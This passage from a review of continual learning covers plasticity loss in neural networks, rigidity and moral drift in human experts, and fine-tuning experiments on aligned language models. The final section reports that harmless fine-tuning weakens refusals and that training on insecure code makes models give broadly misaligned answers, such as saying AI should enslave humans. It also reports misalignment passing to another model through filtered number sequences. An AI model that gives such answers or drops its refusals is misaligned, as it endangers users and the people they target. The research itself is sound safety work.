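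### Loss of useful curvature

Prakash, He and colleagues proposed in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) that these changes are all signs of one underlying problem. They looked at the curvature of the error, which is how sharply its slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and each of its eigenvalues λ gives the curvature in one direction.

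A simplified network shows why curvature matters. The error on a new task splits into separate parts, one for each direction, and every training step multiplies each part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size. After K steps the fraction left is

(1 − ηλ)ᴷ

With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, the part of the error in a direction with λ = 1 shrinks to 0.004% of its original size, while the part in a direction with λ = 0.001 only shrinks to 99%. If most of the error on a new task lies in flat directions like the second, the network can't learn the task in the time available, however many weights it has.

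Prakash and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment and measured curvature at the start of each task. A network with ordinary training had many usefully curved directions at the start of the 50th task but only a few by the 300th. They call this loss spectral collapse, and it came before the failures to learn. Networks with more curved directions at the start of a task tended to be more accurate at the end of it.

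Their best evidence for a common cause comes from remedies. Methods that other researchers had designed to prevent dead units or growing weights also preserved curvature when they worked. When Prakash and colleagues removed their own remedy, curvature and plasticity declined together. They also proved that scrambling pixels does not change the learning problem for an infinitely wide, simplified network. This suggests that the damage in the handwriting experiment comes from earlier training rather than the difficulty of the new tasks.

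The proofs cover only the simplified networks, and Prakash and colleagues say that they base their causal claim on experiments. They had no results for language models.

### Sudden and gradual change

In most of these experiments, one task stops and an unrelated one begins. A deployed model's work usually changes more slowly. When a company launches a new printer, for example, customers ask about both the new one and the old one for months.

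Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether networks still lose plasticity when tasks change gradually. They trained a network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, and changed the labels for each new task. With sudden changes and no countermeasures, accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. The researchers then blended each set of labels into the next. The smaller the steps, the less plasticity the network lost, and with 50 steps between tasks, accuracy stayed close to perfect for most of the experiment. Smaller steps also reduced the loss of plasticity in a one-block language model that learned a series of ciphers.

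Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only a little, so training can reach them. After a sudden change, small steps from the old weights may not lead to good ones.

Gradual change probably delays the loss of plasticity considerably, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. In one of Dohare and colleagues' experiments, only one bit of the input flipped at a time, and networks still got worse with all six types of unit they tried, though these networks had only five hidden units. The network controlling the ant also lost plasticity when the floor's friction stayed constant, although the ant's own behaviour kept changing the data.

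### A test on language models

Language models differ from these networks in size, design and the amount of data they process. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. The closest substitute so far is a study of small ones. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models at the AI company Zyphra. All had the same basic design as GPT models, with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers.

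Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, then began again with English. It saw 5 billion tokens of fresh text for each language. The researchers call each of these blocks a task, so one cycle has eight tasks and 40 billion tokens. Some models went through 48 cycles.

After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese. They chose Vietnamese because it is only distantly related to the other eight languages, so the copy had a lot to learn. They measured the copy's error throughout training and calculated the area under the error curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster. They then discarded the copy, so the main model was never trained on Vietnamese.

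At first, most models got better at learning Vietnamese as they saw more of the other languages. The area fell by 0.5% for the model with 53 million weights and by more than 1.5% for the largest. The trend eventually reversed in every model, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treated the turning point as the onset of plasticity loss. The two smallest models reached it within the first cycle, and the largest reached it after 118 tasks, or 590 billion tokens.

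The effect was small enough that other influences could hide it. For example, English text prepared a model for Vietnamese better than Japanese text did. To find the turning points, the researchers had to limit the extra tests to languages that helped by similar amounts and then smooth the results.

A model that has passed the turning point may also still learn better than a fresh network. The researchers compared each model mainly with itself after its first cycle. The model with 27 million weights reached its turning point after 80 billion tokens, but only after 320 billion was it as slow at learning Vietnamese as it had been after the first cycle. Until then, a developer who watched only that comparison would have seen a benefit from continued training.

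### Decline without a change of task

The models also lost plasticity when the tasks never changed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their models with 5, 12 and 27 million weights on a constant mixture of all eight languages and tested them on Vietnamese after every 5 billion tokens. All three eventually learned more slowly, starting with the smallest. The model with 27 million weights lost its early gains after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the baseline test came after 5 billion tokens for the constant mixture and after 40 billion for the changing sequence.

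This result makes it less likely that gradual change would protect a deployed model. It also means that ordinary pre-training uses up some of a model's plasticity, so a model may already be near or past its turning point when it is released.

The usual explanations did not fit these models well. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But of the three models the researchers examined most closely, the one with 12 million weights lost the most plasticity, and its share of inactive units did not rise after the fifth cycle. The average weight size kept growing in one model while it was still getting better at learning Vietnamese, and shrank for a time in another that was getting worse. Some attention heads, the parts that select which earlier words to use, began to spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and others concentrated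 it on a few words. Neither pattern consistently matched the decline in plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not measure curvature, so their results neither support nor contradict Prakash and colleagues' explanation.

### The scaling law

To relate the turning point to the size of the model, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of tasks before plasticity starts to decline. For the model with 106 million weights, P^0.8269 is about 4.33 million, and multiplying by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ gives 56 tasks. The experiment gave 62. The law's predictions for all eight models are as follows:

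| Weights (millions) | Observed onset (tasks) | Onset from the law (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 19 |
| 39 | 18 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 138 |

The exponent is below 1, so the onset grows more slowly than the model. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the onset by 2^0.8269, or about 1.77. Larger models would therefore keep their plasticity for longer, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that size alone will not solve the problem.

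The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than the formula suggests. The exponent has a standard error of about 0.10, so it is less than two standard errors from 1, the value at which the onset would grow in proportion to size. With only eight models, the data can't firmly rule out that value.

### How far the law can be stretched

At one billion weights, the law gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is a modest extension, to about three times the size of the largest model in the experiment. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that models with about one billion weights did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pre-trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. At seven billion weights, the law gives about 9 trillion tokens, and the researchers saw no consistent decline in models of that size beyond 2 trillion.

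The agreement at one billion weights is encouraging. The result at seven billion is a weak test, because it would have been the same if larger models never lost plasticity. Springer and colleagues also studied something slightly different. They link the problem to a general fragility, in which almost any change to the weights of a heavily trained model does more damage than it would to a less trained one. A fragile model might do badly after fine-tuning because it lost old abilities, even if it learned the new task well.

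A model with a trillion weights would be about 3,000 times as large as the biggest one in the experiment. Extending the law that far is very risky, as a comparison with other curves makes clear. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also fitted a straight line and a curve in which each tenfold increase in size delays the onset by a fixed number of tasks. They checked each curve by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its onset from the rest. At a trillion weights, the three curves give these results:

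| Curve | Typical error on a left-out model (tasks) | Onset at a trillion weights (tasks) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 18 | 109,000 | 540 trillion |
| Straight line | 31 | 359,000 | 1,800 trillion |
| Fixed delay per tenfold increase | 25 | 313 | 1.6 trillion |

The power law predicts the left-out models best, but not by enough to justify much confidence in its estimate so far outside the data. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. One estimate implies that the model would lose plasticity early in pre-training, while another implies that it might never do so in practice.

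The uncertainty is large even if a power law is the right kind of curve. Moving the exponent by two standard errors in either direction, with the curve fixed at the middle of the data, gives estimates from about 14,000 to 860,000 tasks. This range covers only statistical error. All eight models had similar proportions and nearly identical training settings, and a large commercial model may differ in both. The law predicts when the decline starts but not how steep it will be, which matters more to a company deciding whether to keep training a model.

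### Larger pre-trained models

Direct evidence on large models is more reassuring but covers much shorter sequences of tasks. Besides the models with seven billion weights, *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models of several sizes on general web text, then French, then German. When training mixed in old examples and used a method that reduces conflict between old and new learning, the larger models adapted best to each new dataset and did not lose earlier knowledge. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention another study, by Cho and colleagues, in which models with more than a billion weights learned eight tasks.

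Three or eight tasks are probably too few to reveal a loss of learning ability. The ImageNet experiment ran for 2,000 tasks, the experienced CIFAR-100 network was still ahead of the fresh one after eight stages, and the largest Zyphra model improved for more than 100 tasks before it began to get worse. A large model that learns well from a handful of datasets may also be in an early phase before decline.

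A language model that has lost some plasticity may still be far more useful than a new one. *FIRE* (2026) describes a GPT model with 100 million weights that trained on one body of text and then on a broader mixture. The longer the first phase lasted, the more plasticity the model lost. But when the researchers reset all its weights before the second phase, it did no better than the model they had not reset, so the knowledge it lost was worth at least as much as the plasticity it regained. A reset does less harm to an image classifier that can learn to tell cats from houses in minutes than to a language model, which would have to relearn the language.

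## Studies of rigidity and moral drift in human professionals

Psychologists have studied judgment and honesty in people for much longer than anyone has studied them in language models. Professionals also learn on the job for decades, so studies of them offer some evidence of what continual learning can do to judgment and values. The evidence about rigidity is much better than the evidence about values.

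### Cognitive entrenchment

Many psychologists have argued that people lose flexibility as they gain expertise. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane (2010) examined this idea using the concept of cognitive entrenchment, which he defined as a high level of stability in a person's schemas for a field. A schema is organised knowledge of how things of a certain kind usually go. For example, a tax accountant's schema for a small business covers which expenses to expect and which to query. It helps her work quickly, but it may also make her slow to notice that a client who earns his living from online videos doesn't fit it.

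Dane argued that how entrenched someone becomes depends on their task environment and attention as well as their expertise. For example, an accountant whose clients and tax rules keep changing has to revise her schemas, while one who files the same forms for thirty years does not. According to a summary for lawyers on the Law Department Management Blog, experts should direct some of their attention to activities outside their field.

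This claim is theoretical. *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* (Phan and Ngu, 2021), also purely conceptual, argues that entrenchment can be useful. For example, a football coach who sticks to one training method saves mental effort and avoids disruption. Entrenchment is then a reasonable tradeoff as long as unusual cases are rare or mistakes in them do little harm.

### A familiar solution that hides a better one

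The clearest experiments use a puzzle with both an obvious solution and a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins introduced this design in 1942 with water-jug puzzles. In one example, people must measure out 20 units using jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3. Someone who has just solved five puzzles by filling the largest jug, then using it to fill the middle jug once and the smallest twice, will probably do so again, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. But there is a shorter method, 23 − 3 = 20. Over 80% of Luchins's participants missed it. On a later puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the five introductory puzzles. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

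Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested chess players in *Inflexibility of Experts*, building on earlier experiments by Pertti Saariluoma. They used a position with two ways to win. Smothered mate, a well-known trick in which a player sacrifices the queen to trap the enemy king behind its own pieces, took five moves. The other way was less familiar and took three. For a control position, they moved one black bishop, which made smothered mate impossible but left the shorter win available.

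Thirty-four strong players looked for the shortest win, thinking aloud and with no time limit. Those who missed it then tried the control position. Twenty-four weaker players saw only the control position.

| Level of player | Found the short win with smothered mate available | Found it in the control position |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not tested |
| International master | 50% | 100% |
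| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

All the candidate masters missed the short win when the familiar smothered mate was available but found it when the smothered mate wasn't, so they knew how to find it. The familiar solution lowered the experts' results to those of players about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, weaker. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(600/400)), or about 3%, of the points.

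All the players saw smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed typically searched for eight or nine seconds, while the grandmasters needed seven, so the players who failed had not given up sooner. Eye movements help explain why their search failed. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) found that a player's first idea draws attention to information that fits it, even when the player believes he is looking for alternatives.

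Experts also underestimate how often other experts miss a better solution. When Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other strong players, the players predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, and one said no master would miss it.

### How far the effect reaches

The effect depends on how hard the better solution is to find. In a second experiment, Bilalić and colleagues used more ordinary positions and asked for the best move. On four problems, international masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. On an easier fifth problem, all the players found it.

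Whether experts reject a familiar solution also depends on how safe it seems. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked players' eyes and found that every expert avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. But in one of Bilalić and colleagues' problems, where the familiar move led to a forced loss, only 13% of candidate masters found the best move, presumably because the danger was harder to see.

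A third experiment tested whether players could drop a rule that no longer applied. Twelve specialists in one opening saw three similar positions. In the first, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square, and all the players recognised that the plan failed. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the seven weaker players did. Most of the players considered the plan and rejected it. A doctor who correctly avoids a drug in patients with kidney disease could make the same kind of mistake by rejecting a new version that is safe for them.

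The results of Bilalić and colleagues support the claim that the best players are the most flexible, but not their broader conclusion that the way to avoid inflexibility is more expertise. A rating measures results, not hours of practice, and the experiments compared different people at one time. Some players may have become grandmasters partly because they were always good at looking past the obvious move. Only a study that followed the same players for years could show whether practice made them more flexible.

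### When the rules change

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg tested adaptation more directly in 1989. They changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the new versions against a computer, as Bilalić and colleagues recount. The experts had more trouble than the novices when the deep structure of the game changed, but less when its appearance changed. They presumably relied on automatic procedures that no longer applied. They still played the modified game better than the novices did.

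Bilalić and colleagues objected that a game with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is a fair objection to using the study as evidence about expertise within a field. It matters less to the question of how experienced workers cope when their jobs change, because new laws and products change the rules of real jobs. The main limitation is that the experts stayed ahead even though they had more difficulty adapting, so their experience was still an advantage overall.

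Other results of this kind are less reliable. In 1995, Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass, supposedly because their work had taught them to see the problem the wrong way. A better-controlled replication two years later found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

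### Doctors' years in practice

The evidence from medicine is much more extensive and comes from real work. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with age or years in practice. In 32 of them, the more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. Only two found that more experienced doctors did better on any outcome without a later decline. One of the larger studies followed 39,007 patients admitted with heart attacks and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated.

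The pattern was clearest for knowledge, which declined with experience in all 12 studies. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely than older doctors to believe in heart attack treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and less likely to believe in ones that trials had discredited. Most of the other studies measured how closely doctors followed current standards. Choudhry and colleagues noted that experienced doctors might still have better judgment in complex cases, but that researchers had not rigorously assessed this. The studies are therefore weak evidence about judgment.

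A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021), reached a different conclusion from research published between June 2004 and November 2020. Of 63 evaluations, 43% linked experience to better care on at least some measures, 35% found no association and 22% linked it to worse care. In the 2005 review, the equivalent figure for worse care was 73%. The benefits of experience were clearest for safety, particularly in surgery. Newer studies may have measured different things, or the generation of doctors that did badly in the older studies may have retired. Either way, the evidence no longer supports a general claim that doctors get worse with experience.

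### Patient volume and mortality

Older doctors might treat sicker patients, which would bias a comparison of outcomes by physician age. To reduce this bias, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017), in *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, studied hospitalists, doctors who work only in hospitals and usually treat whoever arrives during their shift. They compared doctors within the same hospital, using 736,537 admissions of patients aged 65 or over.

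After adjustment, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, and 12.1% when the doctor was 60 or over. If age caused the whole difference, there would be one extra death for every 77 patients treated by the older doctors. But the difference depended strongly on how many patients a doctor saw. The odds of death rose by 19% for each additional ten years of the doctor's age among doctors with fewer than about 90 admissions a year, and by 6% among those with 91 to 200. There was no clear increase among those with more than 200.

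Frequent practice may protect a doctor's skills. However, Tsugawa and colleagues noted that declining skills could instead lead doctors to see fewer patients, either by choice or because their hospitals encourage it.

In two studies of surgeons, by contrast, older surgeons' patients did slightly better. *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (2018), also led by Tsugawa, found that mortality after emergency and other non-elective operations fell with the surgeon's age, from 6.6% for surgeons under 40 to 6.3% for those aged 60 or over. In a Canadian study of 1.16 million patients, *Relation between surgeon age and postoperative outcomes*, each additional ten years of surgeon age was associated with 5% lower odds of death, readmission or complications. Tsugawa's team suggested that knowledge may matter more in general medicine and manual skill more in surgery, according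 to HospiMedica's *Fewer Deaths of Patients with Older Surgeons in ED*.

The results for surgeons are mixed. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* combined ten studies and found 14% higher mortality among patients of old surgeons than among patients of middle-aged ones. The ten studies' results varied widely, so the average may hide real differences between operations.

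### Ageing, outdated training or entrenchment

An older doctor may get worse results because their memory and attention have declined, because medicine has changed since they were in medical school, or because old habits keep them from using what they know. These explanations lead to different predictions.

Ageing should impair familiar and unfamiliar work alike, and most of all late in a career. This is consistent with Tsugawa and colleagues' data, in which patients' odds of death rose by 3% for each additional ten years of their doctor's age up to 60, and by 22% per ten years after that. It is less consistent with the studies in which older surgeons did at least as well as younger ones, since surgery also demands attention and quick reactions.

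Outdated training should cause errors mainly where medicine has changed. Doctors who still believed in discredited heart drugs fit this explanation well. If outdated training is the cause, today's young doctors may not decline in the same way. Hospital medicine only became a specialty in the 1990s, so many older hospitalists had started out in general practice, while younger ones trained for hospital work. Tsugawa and colleagues considered such generational differences as likely an explanation as declining performance.

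Entrenchment predicts that a doctor who knows the newer treatment will still choose the older one when a case looks familiar. The chess researchers could test this prediction because the control position showed what each player knew, but the medical studies have no such control. Choudhry and colleagues suggested that older doctors find it harder to adopt changes that overturn a theory, such as less aggressive surgery for early breast cancer, than to add a technique that fits what they already believe. That pattern would fit entrenchment, but it could also result from ordinary disagreement about the evidence.

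A randomised survey came closer to testing whether experienced doctors respond to new information. In *Impact of a structured case report on self-reported responses*, some doctors read a case report before making decisions about simulated emergencies. The report changed junior doctors' answers in every area the researchers assessed. For doctors with more than 15 years' experience, none of the 25 comparisons was statistically significant. But the analysis by experience was exploratory, and senior doctors may already have known the report's lessons.

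Outside medicine, people sometimes apply the label "entrenchment" after the fact. European CEO's *Why expertise can lead to bad decision-making* describes a 2016 study in which boards with many experts were more likely to harm their company's chances of success. John Almandoz, who co-wrote the study, suggested entrenchment as a cause. But boards decide as groups, so the experts may have deferred to each other. Struggling companies may also have recruited more experts.

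Outdated training is the best-supported explanation for doctors' errors, and ageing may also contribute after about 60. Entrenchment is well established in chess but mostly conjectural in medicine.

### Dishonesty and empathy

Missing a quick win in chess is a mistake, but people don't think less of the player's character for it. To study values, researchers have to measure conduct that people might be ashamed of.

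*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people become more dishonest with repetition. Participants looked at a picture of a jar of pennies and advised a partner, who had a worse view, on how much money it held. In some rounds, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high. Their exaggerations in these rounds grew during the task, although the incentive stayed the same. Exaggeration did not grow when it helped only the partner, so boredom or familiarity with the task probably can't explain the result. Some participants did the task in a brain scanner. Their amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to dishonesty as they repeated it, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty at the next decision.

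This experiment is one of the closest human parallels to value drift, because participants behaved worse over time even though their incentives stayed the same. But they were volunteers playing for small sums in a single session, which is very different from a career. A salesman who exaggerates a little more each month risks losing customers or his job, and the experiment had no such check. The amygdala also responds to novelty, so a weaker response need not mean less guilt.

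Hojat and colleagues (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Third Year*, repeatedly gave students at an American medical school the same empathy questionnaire. Scores stayed steady for two years. They fell in the third, when students spend much more time with patients, and remained lower until graduation. Possible reasons include exhaustion, bad role models and the need to keep some emotional distance.

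Colliver and colleagues (2010) disputed this in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated*. They re-examined the published studies and found average declines of a small fraction of a point on the rating scales. Many students had also not responded, and those who felt worst may have been more or less likely to respond than the others. Surveys in Japan and Portugal found higher empathy scores among more senior students, but they compared different students at one time rather than following the same students over time.

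Self-reported declines are also hard to interpret. A student who rates herself as less empathetic after a year on the wards may be treating patients worse, or she may have a more realistic idea of how hard empathy is. The evidence is consistent with a small decline in some schools, but it doesn't show that medical training generally erodes students' values.

### Recertification and job rotation

Regular testing is the most common institutional remedy for declining expertise. When Choudhry and colleagues wrote, the American Board of Internal Medicine required periodic exams only for doctors first certified in or after 1990, so many of the most experienced were exempt. Continuing education was often compulsory, but the usual lectures and printed materials had little effect even in controlled experiments.

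The 1990 cut-off created a natural experiment. In a 2014 study in JAMA, Bradley Gray and colleagues compared doctors who had certified just before it with doctors who had certified just after. The recertification requirement had no detectable effect on hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, although costs grew slightly less among the patients of doctors who had to recertify.

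HealthDay's *Greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) reports a study of 7,089 internists who took the board's newer, continuing knowledge assessment. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were less likely to receive low-value tests and treatments. This suggests that the scores reflect something useful, but it doesn't show that taking the assessment improves a doctor. The lead researcher also works for the board that runs the assessment.

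Testing knowledge can remedy outdated training but may do little for entrenchment. For example, a chess candidate master would have passed a test that asked for the win in the control position, then missed the same win in a game where smothered mate was also possible.

Job rotation should reduce rigidity if Dane is right that varied work keeps schemas flexible, but his argument is theoretical. The evidence that rotation can limit corruption is better. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Klaus Abbink (2004) had students play a game in which a company could bribe an official for a harmful permit. When new pairs formed in every round, bribes were smaller and officials granted fewer harmful permits than when the same two people stayed together. Rotation worked by preventing corrupt relationships from developing rather than by restoring anyone's honesty.

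### Comparing experts with networks

Both experts and networks can do worse after long experience, but researchers measure different things in each. Plasticity tests measure new learning, whereas the chess studies test whether players use what they already know, and the medical studies mostly measure current performance. Frensch and Sternberg's bridge study is the closest to a plasticity test, since it compares experts with novices much as plasticity tests compare long-trained networks with fresh ones. The experts had more trouble than the novices adapting to deep changes in the game but still played better, whereas Dohare and colleagues' long-trained image classifiers learned new tasks worse than fresh networks did.

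The proposed causes are also different. In chess, the familiar idea holds the player's attention, and the player can find the better one once the familiar one is no longer possible. A network that has lost plasticity has changed internally, and removing the old task does not restore it. The chess result therefore applies better to an agent with external memory than to such a network. The agent might retrieve a saved solution and look only for evidence that it applies, even when its weights could produce a better one.

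The findings on people and models have no common timescale. Luchins produced a mental set with five puzzles, while the changes in doctors take decades. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' largest language model was trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime before its plasticity began to decline. A doctor's decline over twenty years therefore can't be used to estimate how many months a deployed model could keep learning safely.

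Long-term practice seems to have opposite effects on people and neural networks. The best chess players are the most flexible, and hospitalists who treat many patients show no clear decline with age. In networks trained with ordinary methods, more training often helps at first but eventually reduces plasticity. One older study of 454 doctors found a similar rise and fall, in which doctors with 6 to 15 years in practice gave the most appropriate care. But it compared doctors of different generations, and a similar pattern is not evidence of the same cause.

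Of the remedies for rigidity in human experts, variety could do the most harm if developers applied it to neural networks. Dane expects varied work to keep experts flexible, but Abbas and colleagues' Atari agent lost much of its ability to learn while rotating between games. Moving a network between tasks would be a poor way to preserve that ability unless the training method also changed.

The analogy is even weaker for values. Garrett and colleagues' explanation involves an emotional response that fades with repetition, and there is no reason to assume a language model has one. A model's misconduct could still escalate through alignment tipping, in which rewarded departures become more frequent, but the cause would be its training, and experiments on models would have to show this.

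The best-supported explanation for doctors' errors is outdated training, which is an argument for continual learning. A doctor who still prescribes what she learned in 1985 is like a frozen model with a knowledge cutoff, and the usual advice to her is to keep learning.

Developers can also compare a learning model with its original checkpoint, which avoids a problem in research on people. Nobody can compare a sixty-year-old doctor with an exact copy of her at thirty, so differences between generations always complicate the results. Developers can also adapt the chess design by giving an agent a task that its saved routine solves adequately, and then a version in which the routine no longer works. An agent that finds the better method only in the second version has the knowledge but doesn't use it when the routine is adequate.

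## Experiments that train an aligned model further

Researchers can directly test whether further learning changes a language model's values by training an aligned checkpoint on chosen data and comparing the result with the original. Most of these experiments involve only one or a few rounds of training, so they are better evidence that values can change than of how fast they would change in deployment.

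### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, without adding anything harmful. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories, such as fraud and malware. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that received the worst grade.

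| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (pictures) | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model went through the data only once. Even the worst-affected model received the worst grade on only about a third of the requests. A small set of deliberately harmful examples did far more damage. In both models, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

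Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but additional passes through the same data did not always do so. Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of good refusals into the Alpaca data. After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% without these examples, 19.7% with 500 of them, and 22.1% with 1,000. The examples helped, but both rates remained well above the 5.5% measured before training.

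*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models became less safe after training on mathematics problems, sentiment labels and code. Experiments from 2026, described below, showed the same effect in newer models.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

A model with weaker refusals mainly endangers people who ask it for something harmful, or their victims. In other experiments, models began to give harmful answers to innocent questions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning about it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

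The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The trained version gave them about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, and a trained version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They had selected the eight questions partly because the answers were interesting, which inflates the rate. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

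The control experiments are more informative than the headline figure. Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for instance to teach a class. Since the flawed code was identical in both cases, the model must have learned something from the context. Betley and colleagues suggest that it learned the apparent intent of an assistant who secretly adds flaws to a customer's program. If they are right, a support agent that learns to bluff about printers might also learn to mislead customers about other things.

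The models trained on flawed code usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A developer who tracked only the refusal rate could therefore miss broad misalignment.

Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks. Several groups have found that this training strengthens certain patterns of activity inside the models, including one that resembles a toxic persona. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) lists several competing explanations for the effect, and nobody has yet tested them against one another under the same conditions.

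For a model that learns at work, the proportion of bad examples matters. In one study that Betley and colleagues review, at least 75% of the code had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared. Few customers' work would contain that many bad examples. However, a developer can't always recognise bad data by reading it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. A company could therefore pass on misalignment by training new checkpoints on the output of one that had already drifted.

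### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A model has no separate compartment for refusals. The weights that help it follow instructions also help determine when it declines to. In a much simplified model, suppose that it answers a request whenever

c − kd > 0

Here c is the model's general readiness to comply, d is 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for a harmless one, and k is how heavily danger counts. With c = 1 and k = 3, the score is 1 for harmless requests and −2 for dangerous ones, so the model answers the first and refuses the second. Suppose the model then trains on thousands of harmless requests, all of them answered. This raises c but doesn't change k, because d is 0 in every example. Once c is above 3, the model also answers dangerous requests, though it has never trained on one. Adding some refusals to the data would reduce this effect, as Qi and colleagues found.

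Real models have far more than two relevant weights, but refusals seem to depend on a small fraction of them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that alignment training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and relies on sparse regions of the network. Small changes from new training can therefore be enough to disturb refusals.

### The safety basin

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, use a geometric picture from earlier research. A model's weights are the coordinates of a single point in a space with billions of dimensions. Researchers move the point a distance α in a random direction d and measure

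S(θ + αd)

where θ stands for the original weights and S is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. For short distances S hardly changes. Further out, it rises abruptly. The region around the aligned model where S stays low is the safety basin.

As the weights move, a model's general ability declines more gradually than its tendency to refuse. The basin's edge is therefore hard to notice in ordinary work, because a customer could find the model as useful as before even after it had lost many of its refusals.

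To measure how much room a model has left, Bach and colleagues use a score called VISAGE. They move the weights by various distances in 100 random directions, subtract S from 100% each time, and average the results, leaving out any copy that fails completely. Their measure of drift after t rounds of training is the fall in this score:

drift = VISAGE(θ₀) − VISAGE(θₜ)

The released Qwen2.5-7B model scored 78.5. After training on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, it scored 57.0, a drift of 21.5. The model's attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%.

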